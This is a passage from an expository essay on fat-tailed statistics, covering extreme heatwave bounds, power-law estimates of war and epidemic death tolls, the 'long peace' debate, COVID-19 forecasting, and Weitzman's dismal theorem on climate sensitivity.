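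They said none of the three was fully satisfying and chose the last, which gave a 95% lower bound of 100 years. Scientists usually leave out the event that prompted a study because including it makes such events look too common, but leaving it out may make them look too rare. The upper limit lies 2.5 scale units above μ when ξ is −0.4 and 5 units above when ξ is −0.2, so adding one summer to the data changed the estimate from "never" to once in 1,000 years.

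A thousand-year event is less surprising because many places could have had one. The heat covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so Philip and colleagues estimate that there are about 60 regions of that size. If each region has such a heatwave once every thousand years on average, one should happen somewhere about every 15 years.

They also suggested that the heatwave might belong to a different population from earlier ones, perhaps because dry soil and unusual weather reinforced each other. *Anthropogenic contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* found some support for this at many weather stations, where the curve fitted acceptably without 2021 but poorly with it. If a different process produced the heat, 2021 was something like a dragon king, and the theorem's assumption of a single distribution fails.

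Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, argued that temperatures in 2021 exceeded estimated limits more because of how the limits were estimated than because of the weather. Seventy summers at one station contain few extremes, but a neighbouring station may have recorded heat that the first missed. They estimated limits for 438 stations in the northwestern United States using data up to 2020, then counted how many stations exceeded their limit in 2021. When they fitted each station separately and allowed only for greenhouse gases, over 38% did. Adding drought, El Niño and urban growth reduced this to 28%. Making the fitted curves vary smoothly from place to place reduced it to 10.3%, and allowing for heatwaves that hit many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%. Even at those stations, the 2021 temperatures were within the 95% uncertainty range for the limit.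 However, the data did not include British Columbia, where the heat was most intense.

*Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (Risser, 2024) extended the comparison to nearly 8,000 stations worldwide. It tested the methods on about 1,540 temperatures that were at least 4 sigma above typical yearly maxima and were left out of the fits. Only 16.2% of these temperatures were very likely to lie within the limit estimated by the single-station method, compared with 85.7% for the full spatial model.

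This test scores models only on extreme heat that occurred, so it favours any model that exaggerates the tail. On the ordinary data used for fitting, the simplest model had the best score and the full spatial model the worst. Pooling nearby stations is well justified in principle, but a fair test would also count how often each model predicted extreme heat that did not occur.

Other researchers have approached the problem through physics. *An upper bound for extreme temperatures over midlatitude land* (2023) presents evidence that convection limits the hottest days. When air near the ground becomes hot enough compared with the air several kilometres up, it rises, and the resulting storms cool the surface. *Integration of physical bound constraints to alleviate shortcomings of statistical models* compared physical limits with those from fitted statistical models in a large set of climate simulations,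 and found the physical limits 3 to 8 °C higher. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* (Zeder, Sippel and colleagues, 2023) also used simulations, and found that the standard method generally underestimates the temperatures of very rare heatwaves.

The probability of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave remains uncertain. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to temperatures in Portland, which reached 46.7 °C, and found a fat tail and a return period of 300 to 1,000 years. McKinnon and Simpson, in *How unexpected was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave?*, used a climate model in which comparably extreme departures from average occurred about once in 100,000 years. Temperature must have an upper limit, so the tail of Portland's distribution cannot stay fat indefinitely. A fat-tailed curve may still describe the temperatures that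 matter to the city better than a curve whose upper limit is a few degrees too low.

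## What the records of wars and epidemics show

The toll of a war or epidemic cannot exceed the number of people alive. Yet the power laws that researchers fit to past wars and epidemics usually have a shape parameter ξ above 1, which implies an infinite average toll. To get a usable average from these records, researchers have to add the population limit to the model.

### Two thousand years of war

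*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Most were wars between or within states, but some were mass killings by dictatorships such as Stalin's. The Second World War killed the most people, about 73 million.

They also rescaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, equivalent to 228 million in 2015. China's Three Kingdoms wars of the third century killed an estimated 38 million people, or 19% of humanity at the time, equivalent to 1.35 billion. Rescaling makes the distant past look much more violent than the raw figures do.

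For the 331 conflicts that killed more than 25,000 people, the generalised Pareto distribution fitted best with a ξ of 1.50 (standard error 0.12), or 1.59 when the tolls were rescaled. These values correspond to tail exponents of about 0.67 and 0.63, which means the tails are much fatter than those of market returns, which have exponents of 2 to 4.

Many of the tolls are guesses. Historians often put the toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million, partly because later tax censuses counted far fewer households. But the rebellion may also have left fewer officials to count them, and Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be a tenth of that. To test whether such errors matter, they ran 100,000 trials, each deleting up to 10% of the large conflicts at random. ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the trials. Letting each toll vary between historians' lowest and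 highest estimates barely changed ξ.

Random deletions can't reveal a bias that runs in one direction, such as chroniclers exaggerating the worst massacres most. Dropping the ancient data is a better check for such a bias. Using only conflicts since 1500, Cirillo and Taleb still found a ξ of 1.41 for the raw tolls and 1.47 for the rescaled ones.

### The shadow mean

To deal with the infinite average, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale so that the upper limit moves to infinity. If Y is a toll, L the threshold and H the world's population, the stretched toll is

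Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

This barely changes tolls that are small compared with H. With H at 7.2 billion, 73 million becomes 73.4 million and 1.35 billion becomes 1.5 billion. But a toll of half of humanity becomes 5 billion, a toll of 99% becomes 33 billion, and a toll of everyone becomes infinite. The stretched tolls have no upper limit, so a power law can describe them without contradiction. Cirillo and Taleb fit the tail to Z, convert the fitted distribution back to Y, and calculate its average, which is now finite. They call it the shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data.

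For rescaled conflicts above 145,000 deaths, the reported shadow mean is 36.9 million, compared with a sample mean of 17.7 million. The printed formula and estimates give about 31 million instead, which is still 1.7 times the sample mean. When the tail is this fat, the sample mean is usually below the true mean.

Nearly two-thirds of that 31 million comes from conflicts that would kill a larger share of the population than any on record. Under the fitted curve, about one in 440 conflicts above the threshold would kill more than half of humanity, and one in 1,440 would kill more than 99%. The stretching ensures that no toll exceeds the population, but it relies on the assumption, unsupported by any observation, that the power law continues until almost everyone is dead. The shadow mean is therefore good evidence that the sample mean is too low, but much weaker evidence of the size of the error.

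### The dispute over the "long peace"

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over history. One chapter is about the "long peace", the historian John Gaddis's name for the absence of war between great powers since 1945. Taleb called the long peace a statistical illusion.

In Cirillo and Taleb's raw data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. They conclude that sixty years without one is far too short a time to show a decline. If such conflicts happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of a sixty-year gap is 52%. Even if they had become impossible, the chance would be 100%, less than twice as high, so this test could hardly detect any change.

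For the same reason, the test can't show that nothing has changed. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that the data are neither for nor against a structural change. Cirillo was less careful in his part of a later survey, *Forecasting* (2020), where he wrote that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

The rescaled data are slightly more favourable to Pinker. *No peace in our time?*, a blog post, points out that if violence grows with population, great wars should now be more frequent. From Cirillo and Taleb's figures, it infers that a conflict with 10 million deaths, scaled to today's population, should occur about every 37 years, and it finds none since 1945. Their table gives an interval of 52 years. The chance of no such conflict between 1945 and 2015 is 15% with the first figure and 26% with the second, so the absence of one is weak evidence of a decline.

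Aaron Clauset, who co-wrote the tests of power laws described earlier, used a narrower and more reliable record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He published the results in 2018 and restated them in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019). The 51 largest wars fit a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53. He reports it as 1.53 because he uses the exponent of the density, which is always one higher.

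He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only 5 between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes stayed the same, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. 62% of these histories had a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than 5 large wars.

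That percentage allows the calm to fall anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who had named 1940 as the turning point in advance could use a stricter test. If the 24 large wars were equally likely to fall in any year, 5 or fewer would fall in the last 64 years about 10% of the time. Much of the disagreement about whether the long peace is surprising is about whether 1945 is a date chosen after seeing the data or an obvious place to look.

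Clauset also calculated that if large wars continue to start once every 12.8 years, the calm will become statistically significant about 100 years after 2003. His test could therefore miss a real halving of the rate for more than a century and a half. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he put the wait at 100 to 140 years but thought data on who fights, where and why could shorten it. If nothing has changed, there is a 43% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any given century.

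*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several attempts by other researchers to find a date when the pattern of wars changed. One group found possible breaks in 1950 and 1965 for wars between states. Two others, using broader sets of wars, found a break around 1950, and one of them also proposed breaks in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. These methods can detect a smaller shift than Clauset's can because they compare whole distributions of war sizes. But a method is more likely to find a break by chance when it can choose from more dates, and a break in the sizes of ordinary wars is weak evidence about the largest ones.

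The tail also depends on which wars a record includes. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) compares wars between states with 264 civil wars since 1946 and finds that civil wars have smaller death tolls, with fewer very large ones, although they can last far longer. The tail of a record that combines both kinds can therefore change just because the mix has changed.

Pinker replied to Taleb in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his own claims described the past and that he had never said a great war was impossible. He based his case for a real change mostly on other evidence. Conscription and military spending as a share of the economy had fallen, territorial conquest had almost vanished, and developed countries no longer planned wars against each other. This is a sensible way to supplement a short record, because great wars are rare but these conditions can be observed every year.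 New facts can also weaken the argument. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, about ten years after Pinker wrote, makes his point about conquest less convincing.

He also noted that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. Both claims can be true, in which case there is no single answer to whether the world is safer. A lower rate of wars reduces the probability of exceeding every size threshold by the same factor, but does not change the tail exponent.

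### Seventy-two epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (April 2020), Cirillo and Taleb applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean 4.9 million. The Black Death killed 137.5 million, more than a third of the total.

They fitted the tail to the 25 epidemics that killed at least 200,000 people and found a ξ of 1.62. With so few events, the standard error is 0.52, so the 95% range runs from 0.6 to 2.6 and includes values below 1, for which the average is finite. They again tested the estimate by altering tolls by up to 20% and deleting up to seven epidemics, and ξ stayed above 1. But altering the tolls moved ξ by only about 0.1, a fifth of the standard error. The main uncertainty comes from having only 25 large epidemics, and these tests can't remove it.

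For epidemics above the threshold, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million and a sample mean of 13.9 million. The two figures aren't comparable, because they calculated the first with a scale adjusted to cover all 72 epidemics. With the scale for the 25 above the threshold, their formula gives about 57 million, four times the sample mean. This raises the average over all 72 from the 7 million they report to about 20 million.

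Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a lognormal fits Cirillo and Taleb's epidemic data at least as well as a power law. The two fit the 21 largest epidemics equally well, but the lognormal fits significantly better when smaller ones are included. Simulated lognormal tolls also reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. The estimated tail exponent rises as the minimum death toll for inclusion is raised, as it would if the true distribution were lognormal.

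Corral's criticism is correct, but it makes little difference to the risk. An epidemic that kills more than 1,000 people has a 5.4% chance of killing 15 million under his lognormal and 5.2% under Cirillo and Taleb's power law. For 1 billion deaths, the chances are 0.25% and 0.38%. If we cap tolls at the world's population, his lognormal has a mean of about 14 million, nearly three times the sample mean. Corral does not call his distribution fat-tailed, but it is under the definition used here.

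### The chance of another COVID-19

Cirillo and Taleb's table lists COVID-19 with 133,500 deaths, the count in mid-April 2020. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. Only five epidemics in the table killed more people than that estimate.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly epidemics kill rather than their total deaths. They define intensity as deaths divided by the epidemic's duration and the world's population. The Spanish flu killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. In Cirillo and Taleb's table, HIV/AIDS has killed about half as many people as the Spanish flu, but over a century, so its intensity is far lower. Intensity is more useful than total deaths for judging whether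 hospitals will be overwhelmed, but less useful for judging the overall loss. Marani and colleagues chose it partly because it has no upper limit, which makes the stretching unnecessary.

Their record covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, ending there because vaccines and treatments cut short many later epidemics. The fitted ξ was 1.40, close to Cirillo and Taleb's value. They assumed the fitted distribution stayed the same over time but let the number of new epidemics per year vary, because it had varied ninefold. If a year has n epidemics and each has probability P of staying below some intensity, the chance that all of them do is Pⁿ. Averaging Pⁿ over a 20-year window and subtracting the result from 1 gives the yearly risk for that period.

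Cirillo and Taleb give no yearly risk, but their data imply a risk of about 0.5% a year for an epidemic that kills at least 15 million people. Their table contains 15 epidemics above 200,000 deaths since 1600, or one every 28 years, and on their curve, each epidemic of that size has a 15% chance of reaching 15 million.

| Curve | Event | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb, with the rate since 1600 | 15 million deaths in total | about 190 years |
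| Cirillo and Taleb, with the rate since 1900 | 15 million deaths in total | about 130 years |
| Marani and colleagues | 2.5 million deaths a year | 59 years |
| Marani and colleagues | 7.5 million deaths a year | about 130 years |
| Marani and colleagues | 20 million deaths a year | 209 years |

Marani and colleagues used the official count of 2.5 million COVID-19 deaths a year. Using the World Health Organization's estimate instead triples the intensity and gives a recurrence time of about 130 years. The last row shows their estimate for COVID-19 without lockdowns and other controls, based on models in which deaths in some countries were up to eight times higher.

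They also report a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime, but this is for the uncontrolled version in the last row. For a pandemic as intense as the official counts indicate, their figure of 59 years implies a chance of about 82%. If new diseases emerge three times as often, which they think is possible within decades, the 38% chance rises to 76%.

The two methods agree fairly well on a yearly chance of 0.5% to 2%. They should, because several past epidemics were at least as bad as COVID-19, so neither method has to extrapolate. We can't infer much about far worse events from either estimate. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolated the same curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimated one in less than 12,000 years. Such a pandemic would have to be about 90 times as intense as the Spanish flu.

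### Are single-number forecasts any use?

In 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner debated Taleb and his colleagues in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Both sides agreed that forecasts of COVID-19 had failed. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner cite a hospital's model that predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of the state of Georgia reopening, when the actual number was 896. They wanted to improve forecasts by giving a full range of outcomes and regularly checking them against new data.

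Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, answered that a single number is the wrong kind of forecast for a pandemic, even when it turns out to be right. Their best argument concerns growth. An outbreak that doubles every four days multiplies about 33,000-fold in sixty days, but one that doubles every three days multiplies a million-fold. A modest error in the growth rate therefore becomes an enormous error in the toll. Suppose r, the growth rate multiplied by the time, has an exponential distribution with P(r > s) = exp(−λs). The toll is proportional to exp(r), and

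P(exp(r) > x) = P(r > ln x) = exp(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ)

A growth rate whose distribution is on the border between thin-tailed and fat-tailed produces a toll with a power-law tail, while a Gaussian growth rate produces a lognormal toll. In either case, the average can be far above the typical outcome. In one example, 85% of outcomes fall below the average, and the median is 13% of the average.

The derivation holds only while growth is exponential. Epidemics slow as people become immune or change their behaviour, and data reduce the uncertainty about the growth rate. In their best reply, Ioannidis and colleagues accepted that extreme precautions make sense early on, when tens of millions of deaths are possible, but argued that people should revise the tail as they learn how deadly a disease is and whom it kills. Taleb and colleagues insisted that the tail stays the same however much we learn,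 which is hard to defend for one particular epidemic. Once surveys show that a virus kills fewer than 1% of the people it infects, it is no longer plausible that it will kill half of humanity unless it mutates.

Ioannidis and colleagues also accused Cirillo and Taleb of severe selection bias, because historians remember the worst epidemics and forget the rest. The earliest epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa in the table is HIV/AIDS, in 1920. Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value theory excludes small events by design and that the table probably contains most epidemics with over 1,000 deaths. The claim that it contains most of them is implausible, since only 11 of the table's 72 epidemics began before 1400.

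The first claim is correct about ξ, which depends only on events above the threshold. But missing small epidemics can greatly change the estimated chance that a new outbreak becomes a catastrophe, which a government facing one needs to know. In the table, 25 of the 72 epidemics that passed 1,000 deaths reached 200,000, or 35%. If historians missed 99 small epidemics for every one they recorded, the chance falls to about 0.35%.

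Later reviews support Taleb's distrust of point forecasts, but they also show that giving a range is not enough. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. When cases were rising fast in three of the large waves, and hospitals most needed accurate ranges, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the forecasters' 95% ranges.

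A single number can still be useful if it measures the right thing, such as how likely deaths are to exceed a hospital system's capacity. But Ioannidis and colleagues point out that there is no worst case to plan for. A planner must decide whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and precautions such as long lockdowns can also do extreme harm.

### Old tolls, few events and a changing world

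Estimates of the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century range from 25 million to 100 million deaths, and the upper figure is nearly half the people then alive. Even for the Spanish flu, the range is 17 million to 100 million. Errors of this size affect ξ less than they affect an average, but several of the largest tolls in both records come from societies that kept no reliable count of their dead.

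More research could make the old death tolls more accurate, but it can't increase the number of large events. Reducing the standard error of ξ from 0.52 to 0.1 would require about 680 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths each. At the rate since 1600, that many would take about 18,000 years to occur, and the curve would have to stay the same throughout.

The risks of war and epidemics almost certainly won't stay as they were in the past. Air travel spreads diseases faster than ships did, while vaccines and antibiotics save people who would once have died. Marani and colleagues let the number of epidemics change over time but had to assume that the distribution of their severity stayed the same. For war, the largest change was the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945. The records contain two uses of these weapons, both by the only country that had them, and no war in which both sides used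 them. A curve fitted to past wars therefore gives a probability of a billion deaths without any data on the kind of war most likely to cause them.

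## Climate sensitivity and unbounded expected loss

Climate scientists also have to forecast conditions that nobody has observed. According to *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011), carbon dioxide made up less than 300 parts per million of the air for 800,000 years before industrialisation, but had passed 390 by 2011. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms, on average, if carbon dioxide doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C, but could not exclude much higher values.

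Economists disagree about how much weight climate policy should give to the possibility of high climate sensitivity. In Weitzman's 2009 model, protecting the future against that possibility has infinite value.

### How a Gaussian feedback produces a long tail

Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by only about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warming has side effects that cause more warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. If each degree of warming causes a further g degrees, the first 1.2 °C adds 1.2g, which adds 1.2g², and so on. The total is

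S = 1.2 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 1.2/(1 − g)

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this formula to explain why estimates of sensitivity have a long upper tail. If g is Gaussian with a mean of 0.6 and a sigma of 0.13, sensitivity is 3 °C at the mean. It is 2.3 °C one sigma below the mean and 4.4 °C one sigma above, and 1.8 °C two sigma below and 8.6 °C two sigma above. An increase in g raises sensitivity by more than an equal decrease lowers it because 1 − g is in the denominator.

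This Gaussian also gives g a 0.1% chance of being 1 or more, where the sum grows without limit and the formula no longer applies. The second column of the table leaves those cases out. Weitzman chose the curves for the other two columns so that both give a 50% chance of exceeding 3 °C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C.

| Sensitivity above | Gaussian feedback | Pareto sensitivity | Gaussian sensitivity |
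|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6 °C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 8 °C | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.0003 |
| 10 °C | 0.015 | 0.014 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 12 °C | 0.009 | 0.008 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Weitzman's table gives 0.003 for the Gaussian at 8 °C, but the parameters in his lecture slides, *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), give a tenth of that. Over this range, a Gaussian belief about the feedback is almost the same as a power-law belief about the warming.

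At very high sensitivities, the formula gives a tail exponent of 1, so the average sensitivity is infinite. In the example, however, the exponent falls slowly toward 1, from about 2.5 at 10 °C to 1.8 at 20 °C and 1.1 at 100 °C. The infinite average therefore depends on temperatures that have no physical meaning.

Clouds are the least understood feedback, but RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, points out that they do not cause the tail. The tail remains unless the uncertainty about feedbacks is very far from Gaussian. Roe and Baker concluded that learning more about the feedbacks would reduce the chance of extreme warming relatively little. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*, replied that this does not follow from Roe and Baker's own assumptions. The example supports their reply, since halving the sigma of g cuts the chance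 of exceeding 4.5 °C from 15% to 2%, and the chance of exceeding 10 °C from 1.5% to about 1 in 120,000.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman calls his 2009 result the "dismal theorem". It compares the present with a time about two centuries away. Let C be consumption per person at that time, after subtracting climate damage, as a multiple of today's. Economists often measure the benefit of consumption with the utility function

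U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

where η (eta) measures risk aversion. The value of one more unit of consumption, called marginal utility, is then C^(−η). With η at 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1% of it.

The theorem concerns how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in the future. This amount is the average of C^(−η), multiplied by a discount factor for the delay. If Y is the logarithm of C, the average of C^(−η) equals the average of exp(−ηY). When Y is Gaussian with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average is exp(−ημ + η²σ²/2), which is finite for every σ.

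Weitzman then supposes that σ is unknown. In his model, σ represents climate sensitivity because it sets how strongly a disturbance affects consumption. People estimate it from n observations, which he compares to n scientific studies, and start with a prior that gives a standard deviation of s a weight proportional to s^(−k). As in Gosset's small samples, averaging over the possible values of σ turns the Gaussian into a Student-t, here with n + k − 1 degrees of freedom, one fewer than Weitzman states.

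As consumption approaches zero, Y goes to minus infinity. The Student-t density falls only as a power of the distance from its center, while exp(−ηY) grows exponentially, so the average of exp(−ηY) is infinite. Read literally, the result implies that society should give up almost everything it has in order to protect the future. The same result holds for any utility function whose risk aversion stays above some positive level as consumption falls.

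### Why more data never quite cures it

The infinity arises because the product of the density and the marginal utility eventually grows without bound as we consider poorer futures. Suppose typical future consumption equals today's, the observed spread of Y is 0.5, η is 2 and k is 1. With 10 observations, the product shrinks until consumption falls to 0.7% of today's, then grows. With 100 observations, it starts to grow only when consumption falls to 2 × 10⁻²² times today's.

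More data lowers the minimum level of consumption at which the problem appears, but does not remove the problem. If an analyst fixes that minimum and then collects data, the expected loss converges to its correct value. But with a fixed amount of data, the expected loss grows without limit as the analyst lowers the minimum towards zero, so a sceptic can always question whether the chosen minimum is low enough.

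That question would have no practical importance if we had 100 good observations, because nobody could survive on 2 × 10⁻²² of today's consumption. But we don't have 100 independent observations of how the Earth responds to extreme warming, and a minimum of 0.7% is low enough to be worth debating.

Weitzman sets the minimum by asking what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. Economists estimate the "value of a statistical life" from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work and from similar choices. It comes to roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. Weitzman uses the same idea for civilisation as a whole and calls the value λ (lambda). The minimum consumption is then

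D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

With η at 2, this is about 1% of today's consumption if λ is 100, and 0.1% if λ is 1,000. Ignoring discounting, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of a life-ending catastrophe is qλ/(1 + qλ). For a q of 0.5%, Weitzman reports a share of 83% with λ at 1,000, and the same formula gives 33% with λ at 100 and 98% with λ at 10,000. The result is now finite, but it depends on a value for civilisation that nobody has measured.

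### From the 2007 evidence to current estimates

Weitzman took his probabilities from 22 studies in the IPCC's 2007 report. Their average probability of a sensitivity above 7 °C was 5%, and he judged the chance of exceeding 10 °C to be about 1%. He then allowed for the carbon that warming releases from soils and permafrost. One study estimated that this feedback would add 0.067 to g, which raises a sensitivity of 3 °C to only 3.6 °C, but 7 °C to about 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. After rounding, he assumed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10 °C and a 1% chance above 20 °C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

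They were probably too high even then. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to averaging the studies' upper limits. If one sample has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits for the mean gives a limit more than 15 times too far out, because the small sample counts as much as the large one. One of the 22 studies had no upper limit, so Weitzman had to replace infinity with 8.2 °C before averaging.

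The IPCC's sixth assessment, in 2021, combined evidence from physical processes, modern measurements and past climates. It kept the best estimate of 3 °C but narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C. The very likely range, meaning a probability of at least 90%, was 2 to 5 °C, and the evidence still could not rule out higher values.

Later research has challenged low values more than high ones. In 2025, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* that climate models with a sensitivity below about 2.5 °C fail to reproduce the recent rise in how much heat the Earth is absorbing. The same year, James Hansen and colleagues argued for a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C, well above the IPCC's best estimate.

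Fitting the feedback formula to a centre of 3 °C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5 °C lowers the sigma of g from 0.13 to about 0.1, and the chance of exceeding 10 °C from 1.5% to 0.2%. A Gaussian belief about sensitivity with the same centre and the same 5% chance of exceeding 5 °C would put the chance of exceeding 10 °C at 4 in a billion. The shape of the tail therefore still affects this probability far more than fifteen years of research has.

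Very high warming would also arrive slowly. *Climate Sensitivity*, a set of research notes, cites Hansen's finding that the time the surface takes to respond grows with the square of the sensitivity if heat spreads through the deep ocean by diffusion. The surface would then take 16 times as long to respond with a sensitivity of 12 °C as with one of 3 °C. Anyone who discounts the distant future will give such warming less weight, and people would also have longer to act.

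### The conditions that infinity requires

Nordhaus, who built the widely used DICE model of climate and the economy, accepted Weitzman's mathematics but thought his result held only under narrow conditions. Marginal utility has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption has to fall more slowly than marginal utility rises. The first condition has absurd consequences, since a society with this utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

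Nordhaus also proposed a limit on climate sensitivity. In an ice core from Vostok in Antarctica, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together over 400,000 years. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation should overstate sensitivity and can serve as an upper limit. The sensitivity estimated this way is about 11 °C, and Nordhaus suggested cutting the distribution off at around 12 °C. But this assumes that a much hotter world would respond as the Earth did during the ice ages, which is part of what is in doubt.

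An upper bound of 12 °C on warming would not do much to limit the loss, either. Weitzman cites an estimate that with 11 to 12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would be lethal after about six hours of exposure.

To test the second condition, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50% within a decade made up 1.1% of his sample. He estimated tail exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5, and concluded that with an exponent of 3, average marginal utility would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4. The correct threshold is 3; he appears to have confused the tail exponent with the density exponent, which is larger by one.

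That makes his evidence less reassuring, because economists commonly use values of η between 1.5 and 4. For collapses of more than 70%, he estimated an exponent of 2.36, though the most extreme of these all come from Liberia. National collapses are also an imperfect guide to a global one, since a ruined country can trade with others and receive aid.

His objection about policy is stronger. The dismal theorem includes a hypothetical transfer to the future but no policy. The choice between policies depends on how much of the tail each one removes. If nothing could stop the very worst outcomes, they would be equally bad under every option and would not affect that choice.

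### What happens when the loss has a ceiling

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) argued that marginal utility can be very large but not infinite. In his simple model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption is then worth (1 + T)² times as much as today. He compared an exponential distribution for T with a power law with a tail exponent of 4/3. Under both distributions, the chance of warming above 4.5 °C is about 10%.

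Without a ceiling, the average marginal utility is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the power law. Pindyck then supposed that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give these averages:

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15 °C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100 °C | 13.0 | 63 |

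If the ceiling is below about 10 °C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending. It gives a 36% chance of exceeding 2 °C, compared with 23% for the power law, and moderate warming then causes most of the expected harm. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin does not by itself determine how strict climate policy should be.

The table shows that an analyst who believes the exponential can ignore everything above 15 °C with almost no change in the expected loss. Under the power law, the expected loss keeps growing as the ceiling rises, and temperature records can't determine where the ceiling should be. This difficulty is common to rare catastrophes. For wars, the world's population gave the shadow mean a natural limit, but there is no agreed limit on the value of the last units of consumption.

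As a practical check, Nordhaus suggests repeating an analysis with the cut-off at a probability of 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%. If the recommended policy stops changing, the analyst can leave out the far tail. If it changes slowly and then settles, the tail matters but the analysis still gives a definite recommendation. If it never settles, the recommendation depends on where the analyst sets the cut-off.

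### Whose welfare, and how many people

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the theorem's critics into three groups. One group argued that infinite marginal utility at zero consumption shows only that society should transfer something to the future. Once it does, they argued, nobody's consumption can fall to zero, and the best transfer is finite. Millner replied that this argument requires a transfer that is certain to survive any catastrophe, and that emission cuts can't provide one.

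He then worked out when the theorem would apply to real climate policy. Suppose the density of warming falls as T^(−p), and damage reduces consumption in proportion to T^(−γ) at high temperatures. Expected welfare is finite only if

p > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Roe and Baker's formula gives p = 2 and DICE uses γ = 2, so expected loss is finite only if risk aversion, η, is below 1.5. With the steeper damage that Weitzman has proposed, where γ is about 6.7, η must be below 1.15. Ordinary levels of risk aversion exceed both limits. But this test depends on arbitrarily high temperatures, and Roe and Baker's tail approaches p = 2 only at around 100 °C. The result is stronger evidence that the standard formulas fail when taken literally than that climate policy has infinite value.

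Millner was not convinced by critics who doubted the fat tail itself, but he agreed with those who rejected the utility function. Other utility functions give finite expected losses that depend much less on the tail. Choosing among them means deciding how bad a catastrophe would be, and people's own choices may not be enough to decide that. Millner shows that social welfare can fall without limit even if every individual's utility has a floor, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

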